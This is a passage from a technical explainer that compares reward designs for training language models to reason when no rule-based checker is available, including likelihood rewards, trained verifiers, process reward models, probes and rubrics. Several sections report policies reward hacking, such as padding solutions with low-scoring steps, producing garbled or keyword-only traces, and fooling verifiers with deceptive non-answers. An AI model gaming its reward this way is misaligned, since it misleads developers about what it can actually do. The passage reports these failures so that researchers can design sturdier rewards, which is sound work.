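Subtracting r₀ makes no difference by itself, because all the responses to one prompt have the same r₀ and a group baseline would cancel it anyway. *NOVER* leaves out a similar step as redundant for this reason. Only the lower limit has an effect, since it gives a reward of 0 to every trace that makes the reference answer less probable than it is without reasoning, however large the drop.

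RLPR also drops prompts that provide little training signal. With right-or-wrong scores, a trainer can discard prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, but continuous rewards are almost never identical. Yu and colleagues instead discard prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation. The threshold follows a moving average of the standard deviations in recent steps, because the typical spread changes as the policy improves.

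They tested each part by removing it. TheoremQA asks for applications of scientific theorems, and Minerva is a set of quantitative problems.

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Full RLPR | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Without the no-reasoning baseline | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Without filtering | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Product instead of mean | 33.5% | 34.2% |

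Using the product of the token probabilities as the reward left the model worse than before training. Yu and colleagues did not restrict the length of the reference answers, and a longer answer is more likely to contain a very improbable token, which makes the whole product small.

The mean has its own weakness because it no longer equals a success rate. In the first example above, the model would write the reference answer less than 1% of the time, yet the mean is 0.54. The second and third tokens score well partly because the trainer has already inserted the correct first token. If the first token is the one that matters, such as "No" at the start of a sentence, a trace that reaches the wrong conclusion can still get a fairly high reward. A better trace would get a higher one, but the difference, which the comparison within the group depends on, shrinks as the answer gets longer.

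Yu and colleagues also checked the reward against human judgment. Annotators marked eight responses to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general prompts as right or wrong, and every prompt had some of both. Yu and colleagues computed the AUC, which is the chance that a right response has a higher reward than a wrong one to the same prompt, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward | AUC, mathematics | AUC, general |
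|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Trained verifier | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The mean token probability beat the verifier by at least 2% in mathematics and 20% on general questions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters produced better rewards than the verifier in both areas. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer and has an AUC of 0.61 accepts only 22% of the right ones, which fits the low recall that Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in general science. The reward barely correlated with response length, so the policy could not raise it just by writing more. A hundred prompts is a small sample, but the advantage on general questions is large. In training, RLPR averaged 1.6 points more than the verifier across seven benchmarks.

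Unlike VeriFree, RLPR has no separate term for the reference answer. It applies the reward to the whole response, including the answer that the policy wrote. The reward doesn't depend on the policy's answer, so that answer contributes zero to the update on average, and only the trace is trained systematically.

### Log-probability and several traces at once

Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the logarithm of the reference answer's probability. Two methods extend this objective to models that reason first. They treat the trace as a hidden variable, something that helps to produce the answer but does not appear in the data. The probability of the answer is then an average over all possible traces, and the logarithm of an average is hard to estimate without bias from a few samples. Jensen's inequality provides a substitute:

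log E[ π(a* | p, z) ] ≥ E[ log π(a* | p, z) ]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the quantity of interest, and because it is an average of logarithms, we can estimate it directly from samples. Raising it in effect gives each trace z the reward log π(a* | p, z).

LaTRO is the earlier of the two methods. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, combine the log-probability with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀:

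reward = log π(a* | p, z) − β · log[ π(z | p) / π₀(z | p) ]

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A second term, with a fixed weight of 1, trains the model on the reference answer.

Chen and colleagues tested LaTRO on GSM8K with three small models. Phi-3.5-mini rose from 72.9% to 87.6%, Mistral-7B from 47.8% to 67.3% and Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8% to 80.1%, an average gain of 12.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions averaged 9.6 points less than LaTRO, although LaTRO used only the final answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, LaTRO gained 1 point on average. The researchers kept the version of each model that scored best on the test questions, so all these scores are somewhat inflated. They did not compare LaTRO with training that uses a right-or-wrong checker, although GSM8K answers are easy to check.

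A log-probability reward penalizes failed traces severely. Suppose the policy produces two kinds of trace equally often, and they give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The average probability is about 0.45, and its logarithm is −0.80. The average of the two logarithms is −3.51, because the logarithm of 0.001 is −6.91, so a policy that succeeds almost half the time gets a very low average reward.

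Tang and colleagues narrow the gap with a method called JEPO. They sample n traces, average the probabilities first and take the logarithm afterward:

E[ log( (1/n) · Σᵢ π(a* | p, zᵢ) ) ]

With n = 2 in the example, the result is −2.15 instead of −3.51. As n grows, it approaches −0.80. Each trace's advantage depends on how much it raises the average of its group:

advantage of trace i = log(average of all n probabilities) − log(average of the other n − 1)

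If a group contains one trace of each kind, the good one gets an advantage of +6.1 and the bad one −0.7. With separate log-probabilities and a leave-one-out baseline, the advantages would be +6.8 and −6.8. JEPO therefore tolerates a failed attempt as long as another attempt in the group succeeds. (The full method also divides the advantages by their standard deviation and limits them to the range from −1 to 1, since log-probabilities vary so widely.)

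The averaging also changes the answer term, because differentiating the logarithm of the average weights each trace by its share of the group's total probability. In the same group, the good trace gets 99.9% of the weight. The objection about the 7 apples therefore applies to LaTRO and to JEPO with a single trace, but much less to JEPO with several. Tang and colleagues found that the answer term worked best with a coefficient of 0.01 or less for short answers and about 1 for long ones.

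The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on MATH with four traces per question and compared JEPO with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used algebra software to check the answers. Training with the checker gave better results on the training questions. On held-out questions, the multi-trace version of JEPO did about as well, even though the same checker measured success on both sets, which favored the models trained with it. They suspect that training with the checker overfitted. The single-trace version of JEPO did worse than either. The multi-trace result weakens the claim by Zhou and colleagues that log-probability methods consistently trail checkers, but it doesn't settle whether the logarithm or the plain probability is better, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested directly.

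### Ranking the traces by perplexity

*NOVER* starts from the perplexity of the reference answer, adjusted for the length of the trace:

P = exp( − log π(a* | p, z) / (|a*| · N) ), where N = 1 + log |z|

Here |z| is the number of tokens in the trace, and N is at least 1. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes P, so the reward doesn't shift with every update.

Perplexities differ so widely between prompts that using them directly made training unstable, so *NOVER* converts them to ranks within the group. For questions with a definite answer, only the response with the lowest perplexity gets a reward. For open-ended tasks, the responses in a group of eight receive 1, 7/8, 6/8 and so on, from lowest perplexity to highest. Each response also earns an efficiency reward equal to the share of the other responses that have both a longer trace and a higher perplexity. A response with incorrect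 tags gets neither reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on seven data sets, including general reasoning, story writing, questions about emotions, and translation. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3%, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data and 31.1% before training. On the WebInstruct questions, it scored 36.6%, compared with 30.0% when trained with a verifier made for that data set.

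The results also include two failures. In the first, early versions, which lacked the efficiency reward and the updated copy, learned to exploit the reward. Some runs ended in very long, garbled traces. In others, the policy nearly stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the name of the subject. *NOVER* attributes this to the growing mismatch between the policy and the model that computed the reward. The length adjustment may have contributed to the long traces, because N grows with |z|. If the ordinary perplexity is 5.4, P is about 1.35 for a trace of 100 tokens and 1.27 for one of 400, so the longer trace ranks higher even though the answer is no more probable. The full method ran for over 200,000 steps without either problem, but the early runs show that a likelihood reward does not rule out reward hacking.

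The second failure involved questions with false premises. One data set asks what a character thinks of a film when that character missed the conversation about it. The right response is that the question has no answer. Supervised fine-tuning scored 29.7% and *NOVER* 23.4%. The policy rarely gave that response, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy samples. Like RLPR, *NOVER* has no term that trains the policy on the reference answer itself. Adding one might help here.

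The method also works when the model writes an assessment instead of an answer. In one experiment, the model wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the reference text was a set of criteria for a good story. Training treated the story as the trace and rewarded stories that made the criteria more probable. Accuracy on the story task rose from 50.8% with standard *NOVER* training to 64.4%, without any example stories in the training data.

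### Right answers in other words

All these rewards depend on the wording of one reference answer. They therefore share the defect of exact string matching, which rejects "12.0" when the reference is "12". The derivation of VeriFree assumed that only one string was correct. Without that assumption, the probability of success is a sum over the set A of all acceptable answers:

π(A | p, z) = Σ π(a | p, z), for all a in A

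Tang and colleagues point out that this sum is usually impractical to compute because it requires listing every acceptable answer. They therefore recommend ordinary reinforcement learning wherever a good checker exists.

Low rewards are harmless if every trace in a group loses the same share of its reward, because the group baseline compares traces only with each other. They are harmful when different traces lead to different wordings of the answer. Suppose one trace leads to a right answer 90% of the time, but usually in the form "12.0", so "12" has a probability of only 0.2. Another trace leads to a right answer 40% of the time, always in the form "12". VeriFree gives the second trace twice the reward of the first.

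Zhou and colleagues tested how much it helps to have several acceptable wordings of each reference answer. To collect the wordings, they had a stronger model answer the questions in a mathematical training set and kept the answers that a rule-based checker marked correct. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with and without the extra wordings and found that these helped only slightly on four mathematical benchmarks. This is reassuring for mathematics, where answers are short and a model can quickly learn the usual format. But it is weak evidence about questions whose answers are phrases or sentences, which are the main reason to want a reward without a checker.

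#### Conditional Expectation Reward

Xiao and colleagues keep the answer that the policy wrote and ask how closely it is associated with the reference answer. Their reward, CER, uses the other traces in the group:

CER(a) = Σⱼ π(a | p, zⱼ) · π(a* | p, zⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a | p, zⱼ)

This is a weighted average of the probability of the reference answer a*, in which the traces most likely to produce the answer a get the most weight. If a and a* mean the same thing, the same traces should make both likely.

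One of their examples asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". Suppose the policy samples three traces with these (invented) probabilities.

| Trace | "No" | "It is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

For "It is not deterministic", the reward is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.7, or about 0.54. "No" gets 0.52 and "Yes" gets 0.1. An exact-match checker would have given "No" a 1 and the other two answers 0. The division also prevents a long paraphrase from being penalized for its low probability, since that probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the actual experiment, the policy answered this question in 10 different wordings across 16 responses, and all the answers with the right meaning received positive rewards.

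Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER equals the average exact-match score. CER therefore redistributes credit from exact copies of the reference, which usually get less than 1, to other answers. Because the equality holds for every setting of the model's parameters, differentiating the whole reward during training would give the same average update as exact matching. They instead treat the reward as a fixed number during each update, which allows paraphrases to become more likely.

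The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks after training on their general questions.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% |
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| Trained verifier | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| CER | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| Average of CER and rules | 49.0% | 52.5% |

CER scored almost 4 points higher than VeriFree but at most 1 point higher than the trained verifier. After training on mathematics, it scored within 0.3 points of the rule-based checker, so it offers no improvement there over rules that already work.

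It also takes more computation, because the model has to evaluate each distinct answer after each trace. With 16 responses, this can require 272 evaluations per question. Training the 4B model took 67.4 hours, compared with 54.7 hours with the rule-based checker. Using only four traces in the formula reduced the time to 55.6 hours and still gave an average of 48.0%.

The main weakness of CER is that it can also reward a wrong answer that is associated with the reference. On a counting question whose answer is 14, the response 14 received a reward of 0.752, 13 received 0.313, and 94 received almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues present the reward for 13 as sensible because the answer is close, but it is still wrong, and training would make it more likely if most of the answers in its group were worse.

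#### A bonus for different answers

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, worry about the effect on the policy over time. If only the reference wording earns the full reward, the policy may lose its ability to say things in other ways. They keep RLPR's mean token probability, r, and add a small bonus when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference answer:

reward = 0.99 · r(a*) + 0.01 · gap, if the gap is at most r(a*) / 10

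The gap is r(a*) − r(a), the mean probability of the reference answer minus that of the policy's own answer, or 0 if the policy's answer is more probable. The policy earns a bonus only if the gap is small enough. If the reference answer has a mean probability of 0.8, for example, an answer with 0.75 earns the bonus and an answer with 0.6 does not. The rationale is that two answers with similar probabilities after the same trace probably agree. This is a weak test of whether they mean the same thing, since a wrong answer can also be nearly as probable as the reference.

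The researchers had another model reword the reference answers. DARL gave both the original and the reworded versions a higher probability than RLPR did. With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL also scored higher than RLPR on benchmarks, averaging 51.3% against 50.0% on six reasoning benchmarks and 46.5% against 37.0% on seven benchmarks of logic, programming and writing.

These comparisons overstate what the bonus achieves. Most of the reasoning gain comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 16.3% to 23.3%. The other five reasoning benchmarks improved by 0.2 points on average. On three of the other seven benchmarks, Huang, Lin and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus. That version should be nearly the same as RLPR.

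| Benchmark | RLPR | DARL without the bonus | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLogic (English), logic puzzles | 31.9% | 42.4% | 43.9% |
| HumanEval+, programming | 59.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| WritingBench, writing | 67.5% | 67.5% | 70.9% |

About two-thirds of the total advantage over RLPR was present without the bonus, so that part must come from some other difference between the runs. The bonus itself added 3.5 points on average, which is surprisingly large because under these settings it can never exceed 0.001. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify such a small amount, but only in groups whose rewards are otherwise almost equal. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised the average on the seven benchmarks from 43.6% to 44.8%.

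## The case for a trained verifier or reward model

A trained verifier compares the policy's answer with the reference answer, usually with the question as context, and outputs whether they are equivalent. This is more direct than a likelihood reward, which scores an answer through probabilities. Advocates argue that one verifier can replace many sets of rules, because a language model has already learned equivalences from its training text, such as a joule being the same as a newton-meter.

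*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives three correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected and the paper's verifier accepted. One gave the work done on a box as 4.9 N·m when the reference answer was 4.9 J. Another put two vapor pressures in a sentence and gave one to an extra decimal place. The third left out "x =", "y =" and "z =" before the parts of an equation. A programmer could write a rule for each of these, but would need many more to cover physics, chemistry and finance.

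### How General-Reasoner built its verifier

Ma and colleagues began with about 5 million entries collected from educational websites. They went back to the original pages to find questions with human-written answers, then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to select about a million with short, checkable answers. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question eight times, and dropped the questions it always got right and those it always got wrong, since many of the latter were probably faulty. They also dropped mathematics below university level, which left about 230,000 questions.

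Ma and colleagues also used Gemini's attempts at these questions to train the verifier. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate verdicts on whether each attempt matched the reference answer. The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with "true" or "false". Gemini could have judged the responses itself, but calling such a large model for each one would have cost too much.

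When the policy trains, a response with no recognizable final answer gets −0.5. If the verifier accepts the answer, the reward is

reward = 1 − 0.05 · min(10, d)

where d is the difference in length between the answer and the reference answer. An accepted answer therefore earns between 0.5 and 1, and the policy does best if its answers are about as long as the references.

Ma and colleagues tested the verifier on 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct. The verifier accepted 78.7% of them, while a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The gap was largest for answers in the form of lists or text, and for subjects such as physics and engineering. This is good evidence that the verifier recognizes more right answers than the rules do. The test doesn't show how many wrong answers the verifier accepts, because it included only answers that Gemini thought were right. The verifier was also trained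 on Gemini's verdicts, which makes the test easier for it.

The effect on training was much smaller than these percentages suggest. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with each reward.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rule-based checker | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6% | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 26.3% | 37.9% | 39.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
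| Mathematics, average | 40.3% | 50.0% | 50.4% |

The rules recognized far fewer right answers than the verifier, but they still produced most of the improvement. The verifier might help more in a longer run, since on MMLU-Pro the model trained with rules stopped improving at about step 60, while the model trained with the verifier was still improving at step 120.

### Consulting the model only after a rejection

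Rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong mathematical answer, so a second check is useful mainly when they reject one. A hybrid applies the rules to every response first, then uses a model to check only the ones they reject. This saves computation and keeps the precision of the rules for every answer they accept.

*TinyV* describes a hybrid verifier that includes a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same name. The developers collected 638,000 answers labeled correct or incorrect. Some were real answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and others were correct answers that a larger model had rewritten in equivalent forms, for instance with different notation or rounding. The developers fine-tuned the small model on 159,000 of these examples, half correct and half incorrect. It outputs only "True" or "False". They also tried a version that writes an analysis first, but it was too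 slow for reinforcement learning.

The hybrid can provide a training signal for questions that would otherwise give none. Early in one run, the rules marked all eight responses wrong for half of the questions. Two larger language models judged that all eight were wrong for only 35% of the questions.

Adding TinyV raised the average score on four mathematical benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for its version specialized in mathematics. It made training only 6% slower. However, one of the four benchmarks consists of 250 questions that the developers chose because their answers are hard to check. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points on this benchmark but an average of only 0.2 on the other three, where the specialized model gained an average of 1.6. The developers also chose training questions on which the rules had rejected right answers. These gains therefore show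 what a hybrid can do where rules work badly, and would probably be smaller on an ordinary mathematical data set.

Huang and colleagues, whose audit found that rule-based checkers had high precision but lower recall, tested a hybrid on more ordinary data. It combined the Hugging Face checker with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not trained as a verifier. On its own, the small model accepted only 72% to 78% of the correct answers in four mathematical data sets, partly because it overthought easy comparisons. The hybrid accepted 90% to 98%, about 3 points more than the rules alone, and its average precision was still 98%.

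They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematical problems. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the rules and to 57.3% with the hybrid. About two-thirds of the 2.3-point advantage came from AIME 2024 and Minerva. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but the gap did not close as the runs continued, so using that extra time to train longer with the rules would not have gained as much.

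Zhou and colleagues, who proposed VeriFree as an alternative, object that a verifier has to be a strong model, takes up memory throughout training and is open to reward hacking. Huang and colleagues reduced the memory problem by moving the verifier off the graphics processors whenever it was idle. Reward hacking is harder to deal with. In a hybrid of rules and a model, the model can overturn the rules' rejections but not their acceptances, so the only mistakes it can add are false positives, which a policy can learn to exploit.

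### When the training reward stops tracking accuracy

To improve the small model in their hybrid, Huang and colleagues next had a 32-billion-parameter model answer 1,000 questions eight times each, and asked GPT-4o which answers were right. The small model then wrote judgments of the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a separate set of answers that the rules had not accepted, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

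In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned verifier did worse than the original. To detect reward hacking, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. The training reward stayed close to these grades for about 450 steps, then rose sharply without the policy improving. GPT-4o's grades fell steeply toward the end of the run, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed.

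The same thing happened with two other training sets. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run in mathematics, so it leaves out the collapse. The "other hybrid" uses the untrained small model for DeepScaleR and the verifier by Ma and colleagues for the other two sets.

| Training set | Test | Before training | Rules | Other hybrid | Hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier | Reward departs from GPT-4o's grades |
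|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematical benchmarks | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 55.6% | About step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematical benchmarks | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% | About step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% | About step 200 |

Training with the fine-tuned verifier made the policy slightly worse on general science, where rule-based checks are weakest and a verifier should help most.

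Some verifiers and judges approve empty or generic responses, and reinforcement learning can teach a policy to produce them often. Adding rules in a hybrid doesn't prevent this, because responses the rules reject go to the model, which may approve them. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the weakness because it uses real attempts to answer the question, while a policy in training can produce other kinds of responses.

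Huang and colleagues therefore tested verifiers directly, with 13 kinds of deceptive non-answer. The untrained small model, which had caused no trouble during training, also accepted many of these. The researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to discover the problem. If so, a verifier that is safe with one policy may fail with a stronger one. Larger verifiers did better, but size alone was not enough. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the non-answers, while a mathematical model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

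### Verifiers that give only a verdict

Most of these verifiers, called generative, write out their reasoning before the verdict. Others, called discriminative, give only a verdict. *xVerify* (2025) describes a family of discriminative models trained mainly on long responses to difficult questions. GPT-4o and human annotators labeled the responses over several rounds. In the developers' tests, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was more accurate than every other method except GPT-4o.

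Huang and colleagues measured how accurate several small verifiers are and how well they resist deception. Precision and recall cover only the difficult answers, which the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. The last column gives the success rate of whichever of six representative kinds of deception worked best.

| Verifier | Writes reasoning first | Precision | Recall | Most successful deception |
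|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model, untrained | Yes | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% |
| Verifier by Ma and colleagues | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% |
| *xVerify*, 0.5 billion parameters | No | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.4% |
| *xVerify*, 3 billion parameters | No | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% |

The verifier by Ma and colleagues was the most accurate, but it was much easier to fool than either verdict-only model. The smaller xVerify model had the same recall as the fine-tuned reasoning model, and nearly every attempt to fool it failed.

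Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a verifier that reasons before giving its verdict writes text that the response can influence, and the verdict then depends on that text. Second, a verdict-only model is trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore superficial features. The comparison does not isolate either cause, because the models also differ in their training data and starting points.

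The advantage persisted in training. Huang and colleagues put the larger xVerify model into their hybrid and trained on DeepScaleR again. The average training reward never differed from GPT-4o's grades by more than 0.004. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 21.7% at the end of the run, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint with the untrained reasoning model. This is one run of about 550 steps, but the fine-tuned reasoning verifier had failed well before step 550. Huang and colleagues recommend rules wherever they have both high precision and high recall, and elsewhere a hybrid whose second stage is a verdict-only model.

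A robust verifier does not guarantee a large gain. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, xVerify classified answers far more accurately than the Hugging Face checker, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also note that *TinyV* does not report how often its model accepts wrong answers. In one study they cover, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to problems from MATH and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Replacing good rules with a model of this kind makes the reward less accurate on both wrong and right answers.

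### Scoring each step

All of these verifiers score only the final answer, so every token in a response still gets the same credit. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, so in principle it can penalize a mistake and reward the correction that follows. Developers train it on solutions in which people or language models have labeled each step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, distinguish it from an outcome reward model, which estimates whether a solution will lead to a correct answer.

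Gao and colleagues tested both kinds as additions to an ordinary checker. With a process reward model, the total reward for a solution of K steps is

total = checker's score + α · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

where rₖ is the model's score for step k and α is a weight. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. Adding the outcome reward model made almost no difference, probably because the checker already provided the same information more accurately. Adding the process reward model made the policy less accurate than training with the checker alone.

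This happens because the reward is the sum of the step scores, so the policy can raise it by adding any step with a positive score. In one published example, the useful steps scored above 0.9 and the meaningless steps at the end scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The policy learned to add large numbers of these, and the solution's total came to 146.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. One subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

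adjusted rₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scored 0.97 would get 0 and a meaningless step that scored 0.12 would get −0.78, so padding would lower the total reward. The other remedy rewards the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, which also keeps the total from growing with the number of steps. Both remedies made training stable in experiments with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

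These experiments kept the checker as part of the reward. Removing it can do much more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe *VeriGate*, a 2026 study in which a process reward model alone decided the reward. The reward diverged from true accuracy, training collapsed for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. The study avoided this by using the process reward model only when every response in a group had failed. The model then provides a signal for groups that would otherwise have none, and the checker decides the reward for the rest.

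Another study in the survey shows that a policy may learn from such a model to raise its reward through wording. The researchers trained a policy against a process reward model, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased its responses.

### Scores read from inside a model

A verifier's written verdict leaves out some of the information the model has computed. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovers part of it from an ordinary language model without extra training. The model rates a solution on a scale of up to 20 levels, and the score is the average of all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 18 a probability of 0.6 and 12 a probability of 0.4, the score is 15.6, whereas taking the most probable rating would give 18.

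Finer scores produce fewer ties, which in reinforcement learning also means fewer wasted groups. When a conventional judge compared attempts at a set of computer tasks, 27% of the comparisons were ties. The benefit for mathematics was small, however. Qwen3-8B needed about 9% fewer samples to do equally well on MATH when trained with these scores.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, go further and use the model's internal computations instead of its output. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in these numbers, called features, correspond to concepts such as whether a claim is true. A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature. Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to correct or withdraw false statements in its own long answers. This task differs from matching a reference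 answer, but no program can mark the results of either.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first graded a sample of corrections and withdrawals. Probes were then trained to predict these grades from the features of the original Gemma model, and they replaced Gemini as the grader during reinforcement learning. The probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma rather than on the policy, so the policy could not raise its reward by changing its own features. A separate judge checked that the text was legible and on topic.

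Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost $344,064 for the same steps, or 90 times as much. The probes' ratings were also more accurate than those of Gemma, the model they read. When the researchers generated 256 possible corrections for each false statement and selected the one rated highest, using the probes' ratings succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's.

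The complete system reduced false statements by 58%, while the trained model alone reduced them by 10%. The rest of the reduction required probes to detect errors during generation and the policy to correct them, with the best of 32 attempts chosen each time. Gemini provided both the original grades and the final evaluation, so errors it consistently misses would not show up in these figures.

### Learning the reward from expert answers

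Probes and verifiers need examples of answers labeled right or wrong. Many subjects have good answers, such as popular replies on a question-and-answer site, but no such labels. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) propose learning the reward from the good answers alone. Their method, RARO, trains a critic to tell expert answers from the policy's, and rewards the policy when the critic misidentifies them.

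The critic sees a question with one expert answer and one answer from the policy. It reasons about them and then picks the expert's, or declares a tie. The rewards are

| Critic's decision | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | τ_c | τ_p |

where τ_c and τ_p are settings between 0 and 1. An earlier version showed the critic a single answer and asked where it came from. As the policy approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, and its guesses became a noisy reward. The tie option solves this problem. A critic that cannot tell the answers apart earns 0.5 on average by guessing, so with τ_c at 0.55 it does better to declare a tie.

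RARO trains one language model as both policy and critic, alternating between the two. The critic also trains on answers from earlier in training so that it can still recognize old faults. RARO may have an advantage over a fixed verifier because the critic's next update can correct a weakness that the policy has found.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a set of general mathematical problems; and poetry writing, for which GPT-5 compared each poem with one by an expert. The likelihood rewards in the table use the log-probability or the perplexity of the expert answer, whichever did better.

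| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not applicable |

RARO came close to training with the checker on Countdown, where a critic can confirm an answer with a little arithmetic. It was almost 9 points behind on DeepMath, where checking an answer may require solving the problem, but it still beat every other method that didn't use a checker. Removing any major part of RARO lowered accuracy on DeepMath. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the tie option and to 35.4% without the old answers.

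The comparison with likelihood rewards is less decisive than it looks. It omits the plain probability used by VeriFree and the mean token probability used by RLPR. Countdown is also a poor fit for likelihood rewards, because a problem can have several solutions and the data contain only one. Cai and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure on Countdown: the untrained model's probabilities carried too little information to learn from.

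Poetry is the kind of task RARO is meant for, and RARO beats the other methods there by a wide margin. But GPT-5 still preferred the expert's poem in most comparisons, and the result depends on GPT-5's judgments. The critic has a similar limitation. It isn't given criteria for quality, so it learns whatever distinguishes the expert answers from the policy's, whether or not that is what makes them good.

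## The case for rubrics graded by a language model

A rubric lists the criteria that RARO's critic has to infer. Advocates use rubrics because many useful answers have no single correct form, but people can list the qualities a good one should have. Two doctors might answer a question about chest pain in different words and both be right. A likelihood reward would favor the reply whose reasoning made the wording of one stored answer more probable. A rubric can give credit for advising urgent care and naming the warning signs, so both doctors can score well.

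*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Four other criteria are worth fewer points. A response that recommends the right dose without explaining it gets partial credit, so responses to the same prompt are less likely to tie than with right-or-wrong scores.

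### From criteria to a reward

A simple reward adds up the weights of the criteria that the judge marks as met and divides by the total positive weight:

reward = Σₖ wₖ · cₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and cₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks a fault, so meeting that criterion lowers the reward. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −4, and a response meets the first and third criteria. Its reward is (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 0.125. Without the fault, it would be 0.625.

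Gunjal and colleagues word faults as things to avoid and give them positive weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for every absent fault. Both then divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which gives 5/12 (about 0.42) in the example. The change in scoring hardly matters for training because, for this rubric, the new score is always two-thirds of the earlier one plus one-third. Subtracting the group baseline removes the added one-third, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the factor of two-thirds.

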